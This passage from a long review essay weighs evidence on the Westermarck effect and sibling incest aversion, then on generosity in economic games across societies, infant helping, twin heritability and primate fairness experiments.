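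Marriage records also cannot show whether two people who never married were attracted to each other. In 2009 the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published in-depth interviews with people who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups. Cofnas reports that a third of them remembered a strong attraction to at least one peer and another fifth a moderate one. Slightly less than half said they had been indifferent, and almost nobody reported aversion. Many said that their group had norms against romances between members, which undermines the usual claim that only their feelings kept them apart. People who remembered their group as close-knit were more likely to have been indifferent. Shor and Simchai conclude that members of small groups they cannot leave suppress such feelings because a romance could split the group or end in embarrassment.

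These interviews are strong evidence against the idea that growing up together makes attraction impossible. They are weaker evidence that growing up together has no effect, because the question was about attraction to at least one peer. If a person has seven peers of the opposite sex and an independent one in ten chance of being attracted to each, the chance of being attracted to at least one is 52 per cent. To know whether one in ten is low, we would need the same figure for classmates who had not grown up together. The sociologists Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell read the interviews as support for Westermarck, but Shor and Simchai (2012) reject that reading.

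Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel published two surveys of kibbutz-raised adults in 2012. Children had joined their groups at different ages, so the surveys could compare peers who had lived together for very different lengths of time. Participants rated how appealing or disgusting they would find kissing and having sex with each opposite-sex peer. The longer they had lived with a peer before age 18, the less appealing they found the idea. This result is compatible with Shor and Simchai's, since attraction could fall with each year together and still be fairly common.

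Lieberman and Lobel also asked how wrong it would be for two other people from the same peer group to have sex. In the first survey, Cofnas notes, the time a person had spent with peers did not significantly affect the answer. In the second, participants ranked ten acts from most wrong (1) to least wrong (10), and those who had spent more time with peers ranked sex between classmates as somewhat more wrong. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and differences in participants' own sexual aversion accounted for it entirely. But the average rank of sex between classmates was 8.9, less wrong than speeding on the highway (6.7) and far less wrong than sex between a brother and sister (3.8).

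Cofnas concludes that the effect on moral views was extremely weak and that participants did not think sex between peers was really immoral. He is right that years of living together did not, on average, lead these people to condemn it. Calling the effect extremely weak is less justified, because a correlation of 0.34 is about as large as any in this field. The more important problem is that the correlation appeared in only one of the two surveys.

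Evidence from other countries has similar gaps. In Lebanon, marriages between the children of two brothers ended in divorce more often and produced fewer children than other cousin marriages. Brothers there often lived near each other, so the couples had probably grown up together, but nobody recorded whether they had. In Morocco, young women found a man less attractive as a possible husband if they had seen him daily during their first seven years. Daily contact in the next seven years had the opposite effect, and men showed no such pattern for contact in early childhood. As Fessler and Navarrete say, Westermarck's hypothesis doesn't obviously predict either of the last two results.

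### Ordinary brothers and sisters

Asking people directly how they would feel about sex with a brother or sister works poorly, because most choose the most extreme answer available. When Lieberman and two colleagues asked, women's disgust scores averaged 11.7 out of 12. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, therefore asked about other people's incest. At a Californian university, 186 students ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including killing a spouse, smoking marijuana, sibling marriage and consensual sex between a brother and sister. The students also reported how long they had lived with each of their siblings.

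Among the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, those who had lived with one for longer judged sibling incest more harshly. The correlation was 0.29, so time together accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in their judgements. It was 0.40 for the 46 men with sisters and 0.23 for the 66 women with brothers. Genetic relatedness correlated more weakly with the judgements, at 0.18. That correlation vanished when Lieberman and colleagues controlled for time together, while the effect of time together remained when they controlled for relatedness.

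Time spent living with same-sex siblings had no correlation with judgements of incest. This counts against the idea that long coresidence is just a sign of a stable, traditional family that teaches stricter morals. Such a family would keep two brothers together for as long as a brother and sister, but on Westermarck's hypothesis only the brother and sister should develop a sexual aversion relevant to these judgements. For the thirteen students whose opposite-sex siblings were all step or adoptive, the correlation between time together and judgements of incest was 0.61. With so few people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9.

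Not every study has replicated the result for same-sex siblings. Lespiau and Kaminski (2016), in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, gave stories about incest to 140 French women. The longer a woman had lived with a sister, the more disgust she felt and the more harshly she judged the couple. Time living with a brother had no significant effect on disgust, and its effect on moral judgement fell just short of significance. If this pattern is not due to chance, family background could explain some of the Californian correlation after all.

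Fessler and Navarrete independently ran a similar survey at about the same time as the Californian one. Their 233 students in Los Angeles read about an adult brother and sister who live together, pose as husband and wife, and are found out and arrested. The students said how disgusting they found this, how comfortable they would be living near or working with the couple, and what prison sentence and fine they would impose. Women with brothers and men with sisters reacted more strongly than people without an opposite-sex sibling, and it made no difference whether the siblings were full or step.

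Two colleagues suggested to Fessler and Navarrete that the cause could instead be teaching, since parents with both a son and a daughter have more reason to teach them that incest is wrong. This would also explain why same-sex siblings made no difference in California. If it were true, parents would presumably warn their sons most, because boys are more likely to initiate sexual contact, but the effect of having an opposite-sex sibling was if anything larger for women. This reply is fairly weak, and Fessler and Navarrete admit that they cannot rule the explanation out.

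The two teams disagree about culture. Lieberman and colleagues found that neither the students' own sexual attitudes nor their parents' explained their judgements of incest, and suggested that these judgements come from a different system from the one that handles culturally transmitted values. Fessler and Navarrete, however, found that general attitudes towards sex, crime and punishment best predicted how people in Los Angeles reacted. They also report that Californian students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked sibling incest at 9.4 out of 19 for wrongness on average, against 11.5 for those who had. A shared childhood therefore seems to have added to condemnation that was mostly there without it.

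Disgust also depends on who is involved. In *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012) asked 663 Finnish students to imagine having sex with a sibling, half-sibling or cousin, then one of their siblings doing so, and then a stranger doing so with the stranger's own relative. Students were least disgusted when the scenario involved a stranger. For siblings and strangers alike, disgust was greater when the pair were more closely related. The researchers connect this to inclusive fitness, since inbreeding between a person's brother and sister also reduces the number of healthy nieces and nephews that person will have.

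The theory predicts this result, but so do other explanations. The questions named the student's real relatives, as in "your brother John having sex with your sister Jane", which is far easier to picture vividly than an act involving an unnamed man. Finns also know that their society disapproves of sex between siblings more than of sex between cousins. Only the theory predicted that people would be more disgusted at the thought of their own involvement than at a sibling's, because their own would do them more harm. Antfolk and colleagues did not find this difference, though they might have missed it because so many answers were near the top of the scale.

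### The kinship index

In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tested whether a single mental estimate of kinship, which they call the kinship index, governs both help and sexual aversion. They expected that, as a side effect, a high index would strengthen opposition to sibling incest in general.

An older sibling can recognise a younger one from having seen their mother care for the newborn, a cue Lieberman and colleagues call maternal perinatal association, while a younger sibling has to rely on coresidence, the years they lived together. Because the mother's care is the more reliable sign, the model predicts that coresidence should matter a great deal to people who never saw their mother with the newborn and very little to people who did.

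More than 600 students took part in at least some of the research. To measure altruism, 154 students reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney, giving data on 287 sibling pairs. To measure disgust, students rated or ranked how disgusting they found the idea of sexual acts with their own siblings. To measure moral judgement, they ranked the same 19 acts as in the 2003 survey. The table shows how each response correlated with years of coresidence.

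| Response | Did not see mother with the newborn | Saw mother with the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, ranked among other acts | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Disgust at kissing or sex with the sibling, men only | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |
| Condemnation of sibling incest by others | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |

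The pattern is the same in every row, as we would expect if one estimate lies behind all these responses. It is hard to think of an ordinary social explanation for why years together would affect generosity and disgust in younger siblings but not in older ones. Among older siblings, having seen the mother care for the baby correlated at 0.32 with help for the younger sibling, and this fell only to 0.22 when Lieberman and colleagues controlled for years together. The correlation between help and years together fell from 0.24 to almost nothing when they controlled for having seen the mother's care.

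The evidence on moral judgement is much weaker than the evidence on helping. The 47 and 27 people in the last row are a subset of 186 students. The number, sex ratio and ages of those students exactly match those in the 2003 survey, so this appears to be a second analysis of the same answers, not a replication. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on the main test. With 47 people, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6. The comparison among older siblings included only 30 people.

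The measure of the mother's care is also a problem, because nobody asked the students what care they had seen. Lieberman and colleagues counted the cue as present if a student had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother. Because 84 per cent of older siblings met both conditions, the comparison depends on the few who did not, and most of their younger siblings were step-siblings or half-siblings by the father. Lieberman and colleagues reply that the combined measure predicted altruism better than either condition did alone.

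Once the researchers allowed for coresidence, younger siblings' beliefs about whether an older child was a full, half or step-sibling did not predict their disgust or moral judgement, but did predict how much they helped. People may therefore use what they know about kinship when deciding whom to help, while their sexual feelings may depend more on how they grew up. In pairs where the younger child knew that the older one was a step or adoptive sibling, more years together still went with more help and, among men, more disgust, but there were only 22 and 16 such pairs.

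The kinship index could also explain Wolf's puzzle about Taiwanese husbands. A boy whose mother nursed an adopted baby girl would have received the stronger cue whether he was one or seven, so his exact age would not have mattered. The girl was younger, so her only cue was how many years they had lived together, which was fewer if she arrived later. Sznycer and colleagues mention a later analysis by Lieberman that uses the two cues to explain the Taiwanese fertility pattern.

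Researchers also disagree about whether there is a sensitive period. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together predicted most responses better than the age at which those years began. The two are hard to separate, however, because a younger sibling who lives with an older one from birth will normally also spend the most years with them. Luo instead compared age gaps among 322 Chinese students who each had exactly one sibling, of the opposite sex. A gap of less than three years, which should mean closer contact in early childhood, was associated with stronger aversion only in men who had not received the cue of the mother's care. Among these men, the average aversion score was 9.9 out of 14 for those with the smaller gap and 7.2 for those with a larger one. Luo had predicted this result, but the two groups contained only 41 and 34 men.

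### Replication, and better measures of disgust

Sznycer, Lieberman and colleagues later tested the part of the model about altruism in six studies, in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Both cues again predicted help for siblings. A third cue, seeing one's father care for the newborn, could help to tell full siblings from half-siblings, but it had no effect. The link between the first two cues and helping is the best replicated part of the research. The samples included a rural Caribbean society as well as university students, so the link is hard to dismiss as peculiar to American families. However, these studies measured help for siblings and provide little direct evidence about sex.

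Most of the evidence about sex comes from questionnaires, in which people may give the answer they think is expected. A Belgian experiment from 2014, which Sznycer and colleagues describe, recorded facial movements instead. Young women looked at sexual and neutral photographs and imagined doing what the photographs showed with their brother or their partner, while electrodes picked up the small muscle movements that go with disgust. Women who had lived longer with an older brother showed more facial disgust at the sexual scenes with him. People have less control over these movements than over their survey answers, so self-report is less of a concern here. However, families in which siblings live together for longer may still differ in other ways.

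### Differences between women and men

The models of inbreeding give some reason to expect a stronger aversion in women. Women did report more disgust than men in Finland, with an average of 8.0 out of 9 against 7.2, and a stronger overall reaction in Los Angeles. It is less clear that growing up together affects women more than men. Wolf found both sexes equally sensitive, and in the Californian survey of 2003 the correlation was larger for men. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that girls stop learning who their siblings are by about the age of ten, while boys continue. Years together between 11 and 18 did predict men's judgements and not women's, but they proposed this explanation after seeing that result.

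A more specific prediction is that women should avoid male relatives most on the days when they can conceive. Lieberman and others had reported that 48 women made fewer and shorter phone calls to their fathers on those days, but not to their mothers. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* (Holzleitner, Driebe and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the effect in larger samples. In the first study, 199 women gave saliva samples for hormone tests and compared faces, some of them altered to resemble their own. The women generally liked the faces that resembled them, and they did not like the male ones any less when their hormones indicated high fertility.

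In the second study, 794 women kept an online diary for up to 70 days. They did not seek less contact with their families on fertile days. The data on male relatives came only from single women, who rarely reported seeing any, and Holzleitner and colleagues say it is right to remain uncertain about that result. This failed prediction is not a serious problem for Westermarck, because a woman who is never attracted to her brother would gain almost nothing from being even less attracted to him for a few days each month.

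### Siblings who have sexual contact

Nearly all of this research concerns either marriages between unrelated people or feelings about incest, but a few researchers have asked about sexual contact between actual siblings. In Canada, Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman found that siblings who had spent at least a year apart before the age of four were more likely to have had intercourse, but not more likely to have had other kinds of sexual contact. They took this as a sign that the aversion applies specifically to acts that can lead to pregnancy. Fessler and Navarrete find that odd, since the other acts usually come first, and note that Bevc and Silverman did not account for family violence or conflict, which might cause both separation and incest.

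*Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,863 adults with an opposite-sex sibling, mostly from North America and Germany. About 13 per cent reported some sexual contact with a sibling, and contact was more common between half-siblings and step-siblings than between full siblings. This figure is weaker evidence against Westermarck than it looks, because it includes passionate kissing and touching, contact began at an average age of about ten, and the most common reasons were curiosity and games. About half of the incidents involved coercion or an age gap large enough to count as coercion. Participants also chose whether to answer online advertisements for the survey, so the rate in the population could be quite different.

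People who had lived in closer proximity to their sibling as children were somewhat less likely to report sexual contact with them. This difference disappeared when Babchishin and colleagues controlled for many other factors, including sexual abuse by a parent, family attitudes to nudity, disgust at incest and sexual interest in the sibling. They conclude that other factors, such as family dysfunction, matter more. But if growing up together prevents incest by reducing sexual interest and increasing disgust, then controlling for interest and disgust removes that effect. Their further analysis fits this explanation. It found a small indirect effect, in which closer proximity was associated with less sexual interest, and less interest with less contact.

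The result for the mother's care is harder to explain away, because seeing one's mother care for a newborn sibling was unrelated to sexual contact even before Babchishin and colleagues controlled for anything else. It was also unrelated to disgust. They point out that every team has measured these cues with different questions and that nobody has validated any of the questions. Until someone does, there is good evidence that seeing one's mother with a newborn makes people more generous to that sibling, but only mixed evidence that it affects whom they desire.

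## Experiments on generosity to strangers

Economists study generosity between people who, unlike siblings, have no shared past and don't expect to meet again. They use games that anonymous players play once, for real money. Delton and colleagues' simulations suggested that evolved reciprocity could make people generous even in one-time encounters. To find out whether it does, researchers have run the games in very different societies and looked for early or inherited signs of generosity in infants, twins and monkeys.

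### Three games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing. The ultimatum game is the same, except that the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, so a first player who expects this offers the smallest amount possible.

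In the public-goods game, several players each choose how much of their money to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each put in. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used groups of four, gave each player 20 units and multiplied the fund by 1.6. Each unit contributed therefore pays 0.4 to every player, so its contributor loses 0.6 overall. This means that in a single round, a player always earns most by contributing nothing. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 units. If three do and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

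Real players seldom behave like this. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarises the usual results among students and compares them with results from 15 small-scale societies.

| Game | Self-interested choice | Students, average | Small-scale societies, range of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give nothing | 20–30% | 20–32% (three groups) |
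| Ultimatum | Offer the smallest possible amount | 40–45% | 25–57% |
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | 40–60% | 22–65% (six groups) |

Offers in the ultimatum game are the hardest to interpret, because a selfish player who expects others to reject low offers will also offer a lot. The dictator game removes that motive, because the recipient can't reject the offer.

### Markets, religion and fairness

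The comparison of societies began in 1996, when Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, who practise slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent of the money on average, and their most common offer was 15 per cent. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent, yet the recipients rejected only one. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered an average of 48 per cent in the same game.

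Twelve field researchers then took the games to foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries, with stakes of at least a day's wage. No society behaved as pure self-interest predicts, but they differed widely. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. The Tsimane of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers, though nearly half were 30 per cent or lower. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

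Sex, age, education and relative wealth did not predict individual offers once Henrich and colleagues allowed for differences between societies. Two things did predict a society's average offer: how far people relied on markets, and how much their livelihood depended on cooperating with people outside the immediate family. Together these accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between societies. The measures were rough, though, because the researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone was satisfied with the order.

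A second project used a better measure of market integration, the percentage of its calories that a household buys rather than grows, hunts or fishes for. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, studied 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the stake, and populations that bought more of their food gave more. The correlation was 0.72, although with only 15 populations the true figure could be from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Followers of Islam or Christianity offered roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more in the dictator and ultimatum games than people with a local religion or none.

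The result for religion is much weaker than the result for markets. On average, 89 per cent of each population followed one of the two world religions, so there were few people to compare them with. The effect on offers also disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, and they call any conclusion about religion tentative. The market result survived the same control, but it is only a correlation. Trade may teach people to be fair to strangers, or fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade.

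Experience of markets seems to go with more equal splits on average, but it doesn't reliably make people generous. Students live in thoroughly commercial societies, yet their most common gift in the dictator game is nothing, whereas few or none of the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane players in the first project gave nothing. The Au are an exception in the other direction. They bought about 1 per cent of their food but made relatively high offers, and Henrich and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a second New Guinea population to check whether the result was a fluke.

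*Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* reports that people with higher incomes were more inclined to return favours in 69 of 76 countries. This does not contradict the first project's finding that wealth did not predict offers, because returning a favour is different from giving to a stranger who has done nothing for you.

### Paying to punish on someone else's behalf

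For Prinz, a moral attitude includes anger at people who wrong somebody else. The third-party punishment game comes closer to measuring this than the other games do. For example, one player divides $100 with a second player while a third, who has $50, watches. The third player can give up $10 to take $30 from the first. Someone who cares only about money would never do so. In the original experiment, which Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, almost two thirds of the third parties punished unequal splits, and they punished more unequal splits more heavily.

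People in small communities punished low offers much less. Henrich and colleagues asked each player in advance which offers they would punish, and used the answers to find the lowest offer the player would leave unpunished. Their model predicts that in a community of 50 people this minimum is most often zero, meaning that the player punishes nothing. In a community of 5,000 it is most often an equal split, meaning that the player punishes anything less. They suggest that gossip and the threat of a bad reputation discourage bad behaviour in a small village but work less well in a large town, which therefore needs more people willing to punish.

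In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji were far less willing to punish than students at an American university, even when the villagers were the victims. Most villagers accepted offers of zero in the ultimatum game.

Other evidence suggests that anger on one's own behalf is more widespread than anger on behalf of others. *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) found that people in smaller societies gave less in the dictator game but were just as ready to reject unfair offers to themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the second project's finding that people in larger communities also rejected more in the ultimatum game. The difference between village size and the size of a whole society may explain part of the disagreement. Still, both analyses found less generosity or less punishment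 on others' behalf in smaller groups, which is evidence against the view that humans everywhere have a strong evolved urge to defend strangers from unfairness.

Adding a potential punisher also did not make people more generous. Average offers were usually lower than in the dictator game, and Henrich and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Perhaps the prospect of a fine made some players think about the penalty for being unfair instead of what they owed the other person.

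### Why give when nothing can come back?

Researchers explain giving in anonymous one-off games in three main ways. On the reciprocity account, which Delton and colleagues' model supports, people respond emotionally to the game as they would to ordinary life, where a stranger may turn out to be a future partner. On the norms account, people have learned how their community expects them to treat a stranger and have come to want to act that way, even when nobody is watching. On the confusion account, many players are trying to make money but haven't worked out how.

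The differences between societies favour the norms account over the simplest version of the reciprocity account. If people were just misapplying feelings that evolved in small groups, we would expect fairly similar behaviour everywhere. A defender of reciprocity could reply that the evolved response adjusts to local information. People in a market town have often profited from dealing with strangers, so they might be right to expect more from a stranger they have just met.

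Hadza players gave only 20 per cent in the first project's dictator game, which is hard to explain if generosity is a response that depends on the chance of meeting again. The Hadza live in camps of about 40 people, so a player's anonymous partner is very likely someone he will see the next day, and he should be especially generous. Anonymity might explain the low offers, since the partner would not know whom to thank, but the more generous players elsewhere were anonymous too.

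The Hadza give little in the dictator game, but they do share food in daily life. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) report in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* that Hadza children share food with each other while foraging and save some for the adults in camp. Among the BaYaka, foragers in the Republic of the Congo, people who have food are expected to share it, and anyone has the right to ask for some. Recipients in a dictator game cannot ask. If Hadza sharing works in a similar way, their low gifts in the game are weak evidence of how much they give in daily life. Henrich and colleagues themselves say that cash and anonymity bring out the norms people use with strangers in a market.

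*Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* describes a one-round public-goods game in Namibia in which some villagers knew which three neighbours were in their group and others did not. Nobody found out what anyone else had contributed. People contributed less when they knew who was in their group. The reciprocity account would suggest the opposite, since seeing a familiar neighbour is an obvious sign of a shared future. But the result counts only modestly against that account, because secret contributions could not improve anyone's reputation and some players may have been reluctant to give to particular neighbours.

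#### How many players understand the game?

The best evidence for confusion comes from games with computers. Burton-Chellew and Guérin told 616 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, that they would play one round with computerised groupmates that chose at random. A contribution could help no one and would lose the player money. Even so, 82 per cent contributed, and the average contribution was 41 per cent. In the first round with real people, the average was between 47 and 49 per cent. If giving to computers measures confusion, confusion could account for about 85 per cent of what people gave each other in that first round.

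Contributions in public-goods games usually fall over repeated rounds. A common explanation is that cooperative players become disappointed in the others and stop giving. Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested this by varying what players saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent in groups that saw only their own earnings. In groups that saw only what others had contributed, they fell from 47 to 29 per cent, a decline not significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing. Disappointed cooperators should have reacted most to seeing others' contributions, so these results suggest people were mainly learning how to earn more.

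The participants' own answers support the same conclusion. Only 25 per cent knew that a player's most profitable choice does not depend on what others do. When asked about their motives when playing with people, 54 per cent chose making as much money as possible, 28 per cent chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent chose helping the group even at their own expense.

Similar declines occur when players do not know that they are in a game with others. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* describes a set-up in which people put money into a virtual box and receive a return that the computer calculates using the rules of a public-goods game. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games and concluded that learning from earnings best explains the decline.

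But misunderstanding cannot be the whole reason people give to computers. Of the 153 participants who answered the question about earnings correctly, 105 had contributed in the first round with computers. They may have worked out the answer only after that round, but 75 of them contributed again with computers after the main game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm. After extra training, their participants still contributed significantly more to humans than to computers. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* also challenges the confusion account, reporting that telling people explicitly which strategies maximise their own and the group's income had no significant effect on their contributions.

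Critics doubt that the extra training worked as well as Wang and colleagues believe. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments 74 per cent of the trained participants still failed the question Burton-Chellew's team had used earlier. That experiment had only 72 participants, too few to tell whether the confused ones behaved differently. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that there was no comparison group without the extra training, and that people still gave a substantial amount to computers.

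Asking people whether they understood the task is not much help. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent said they had not fully understood it, a far smaller share than fail the comprehension question in other studies. People also gave no more when each contribution did the group more good. This is odd if they were giving to help, but natural if they were following a rule such as "put in about half". Earlier experiments found that people gave more when the return was higher, so the result may not hold for every version of the game.

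Confusion probably explains a large part of giving in public-goods games and much of its later decline. It poorly explains giving in the dictator game, where it is obvious that money given away is money lost. It also poorly explains the differences between societies, because Henrich and colleagues tested their players' understanding and found that it made no measurable difference to how they played. Local norms seem to best explain how much people give in the dictator game. Evolved sympathy or reciprocity may still explain why people can come to care about such norms.

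### Infants and toddlers

Introspection cannot show whether sympathy is innate, as Darwin admitted. One way to investigate is to study very young children, who have had less time to learn it.

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. If infants chose at random, all 12 would pick the helper about once in 4,000 experiments. Infants showed no such preference when the object on the hill had no eyes and did not seem to be trying to climb. Many psychologists took the results as a sign that humans evaluate others morally before anyone can have taught them to.

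The ManyBabies consortium repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 infants aged about five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49 per cent chose the helper, no different from chance. The consortium's *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist. The infants watched the events on video instead of a live puppet show, which might have affected their choices. But a preference that disappears when infants watch a video is a weak basis for claims about an inborn moral sense. Even if the original result had held up, it would have shown only that infants prefer helpful characters, and someone who never helps anyone might prefer them too.

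Toddlers' actual helping is better evidence. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published an experiment in which an adult dropped a clothes peg and reached for it in vain, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full. In control trials he threw the peg down on purpose and did not want it back. Of the 24 eighteen-month-olds, 22 helped at least once, although nobody praised or rewarded them. In a later experiment, some slightly older toddlers received a toy for helping and others received nothing. Once the toys stopped, the toddlers who had received them were less likely to help than the others. This would be surprising if toddlers helped only in the hope of a reward.

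However, learning may have begun well before eighteen months. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite observations of Kalahari San parents encouraging their babies to give things away at eight months. A toddler also gives up almost nothing by picking up a peg. Children are less generous when they have to give up something they want, and Henrich and colleagues mention evidence that they become steadily more fair-minded in games until their early twenties. An early wish to be useful is therefore probably part of ordinary human development, but it falls far short of a willingness to give a stranger half a day's wage.

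### What twin studies measure

Twin studies ask why some people are more helpful than others. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins must come from their genes. A simple estimate of heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for, is

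heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If helpfulness correlates at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, heritability is 0.4, or 40 per cent.

In a 2006 study by Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin, parents rated the prosocial behaviour of 9,424 pairs of twins. Genetic differences accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation at age two and 61 per cent at seven. The share due to the twins' shared environment fell from 47 to 3 per cent. Parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, but teachers' ratings at seven gave broadly similar results.

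These figures don't show that human kindness is innate, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences. A trait that everyone has can have a heritability near zero. Nearly all humans have two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer lost a leg through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation in the number of legs. A trait can also be highly heritable without being an evolved adaptation. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, because it depended on which sex chromosomes a person had.

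High heritability can be awkward for an evolutionary explanation. If selection had strongly favoured one level of helpfulness for a long time, we might expect it to have removed much of the genetic variation. The variation might persist because, for example, new mutations keep arising or generous and less generous people do well in different circumstances. But the twin data alone do not support these explanations, so they need separate support.

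Heritability within one society also does not explain why societies differ. In a 2007 Swedish study, Björn Wallace and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in which ultimatum offers people would reject. The difference between the Hadza, who rejected many low offers, and the Machiguenga, who rejected almost none, could still be entirely cultural. Similarly, the small effect of shared surroundings at age seven does not mean norms of sharing are untaught. If every family in a community teaches the same norm, the teaching creates no differences between families, so a twin study cannot detect it.

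### Monkeys and unequal pay

Finding a dislike of unfairness in other primates would support the idea that the human one evolved. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained five female capuchin monkeys to exchange a small stone for a piece of cucumber. The monkeys almost always made this exchange when a neighbour also received cucumber. When the neighbour received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, they often refused to hand over the stone or take the cucumber. They refused even more often when the neighbour received the grape for doing nothing.

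A monkey might refuse cucumber because another monkey has something better, or because the experimenter could have offered something better but didn't. Later work with chimpanzees gives some support to the second explanation, since they refused poor food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did. In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues combined data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 18 species, and found no evidence overall that animals reject food because a partner receives more.

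This seriously weakens the claim that a sense of fairness is ancient and widespread among animals. The human sense of fairness could still have evolved rather than been learned, if it arose after the human line separated from the other apes. The capuchin experiment also has little relevance to generosity. The monkeys objected to getting less than a neighbour, whereas a person who gives away money in the dictator game accepts less so that someone else can have more.

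### When children in different societies diverge

If part of human generosity is shared across societies and part is local, children from different societies should start out fairly similar and become more different as they learn. Research on children's sharing fits this reasonably well. Lew-Levy and colleagues review studies in which prosocial behaviour appears in infancy everywhere researchers have looked closely, but differences between societies begin to widen at around ages seven to ten. Children are interested in rules before then. Three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object just once in a particular way will protest if somebody uses it differently.

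One experiment from their review separates norms from preferences quite directly. German children aged six to nine chose how to share with another child. Some heard that they could share as they wished, and others that they could share as they thought they ought to. The second group shared more, so they knew of an obligation to give more than they would otherwise have chosen to.

Lew-Levy and colleagues' own study took place in two Congolese villages where BaYaka foragers live alongside the Bandongo, who fish and farm. Most sharing among the BaYaka is unconditional, whereas Bandongo families treat resources as private property, owe help to particular relatives and keep track of debts. The two groups exchange meat, labour and food under another set of rules. Children and adults from both groups played a modified dictator game with a member of their own group or the other.

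Children acquired the norms for behaviour towards both their own group and the other group in middle childhood. The researchers had expected the norms for the other group to come later, in adolescence, when children begin to trade with that group themselves. Bandongo adults mostly said they had learned through instruction, while BaYaka adults said they had learned by watching and imitating. Children in the same village thus learned different rules in different ways at about the same age. This is what we would expect if humans share a readiness to learn norms and get the norms themselves from their community.

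Some willingness to give also appears to be shared across societies. Every society in the first cross-cultural project included people who gave more than self-interest predicts, and toddlers help without a reward. How much people usually give, who has a claim to a gift and how willing people are to punish on a stranger's behalf vary so much between societies that they seem to depend mostly on local norms. But those norms leave much unexplained, because a person's society accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual ultimatum offers in the first project. Most of the variation was between members of the same society, who had grown up with much the same rules.

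## Choices between human and animal lives

Economic games measure how people treat other people. To find out how much weight people give to animals, psychologists usually describe an emergency in which someone can save either a human or an animal, and ask which one they should save.

### What adults choose

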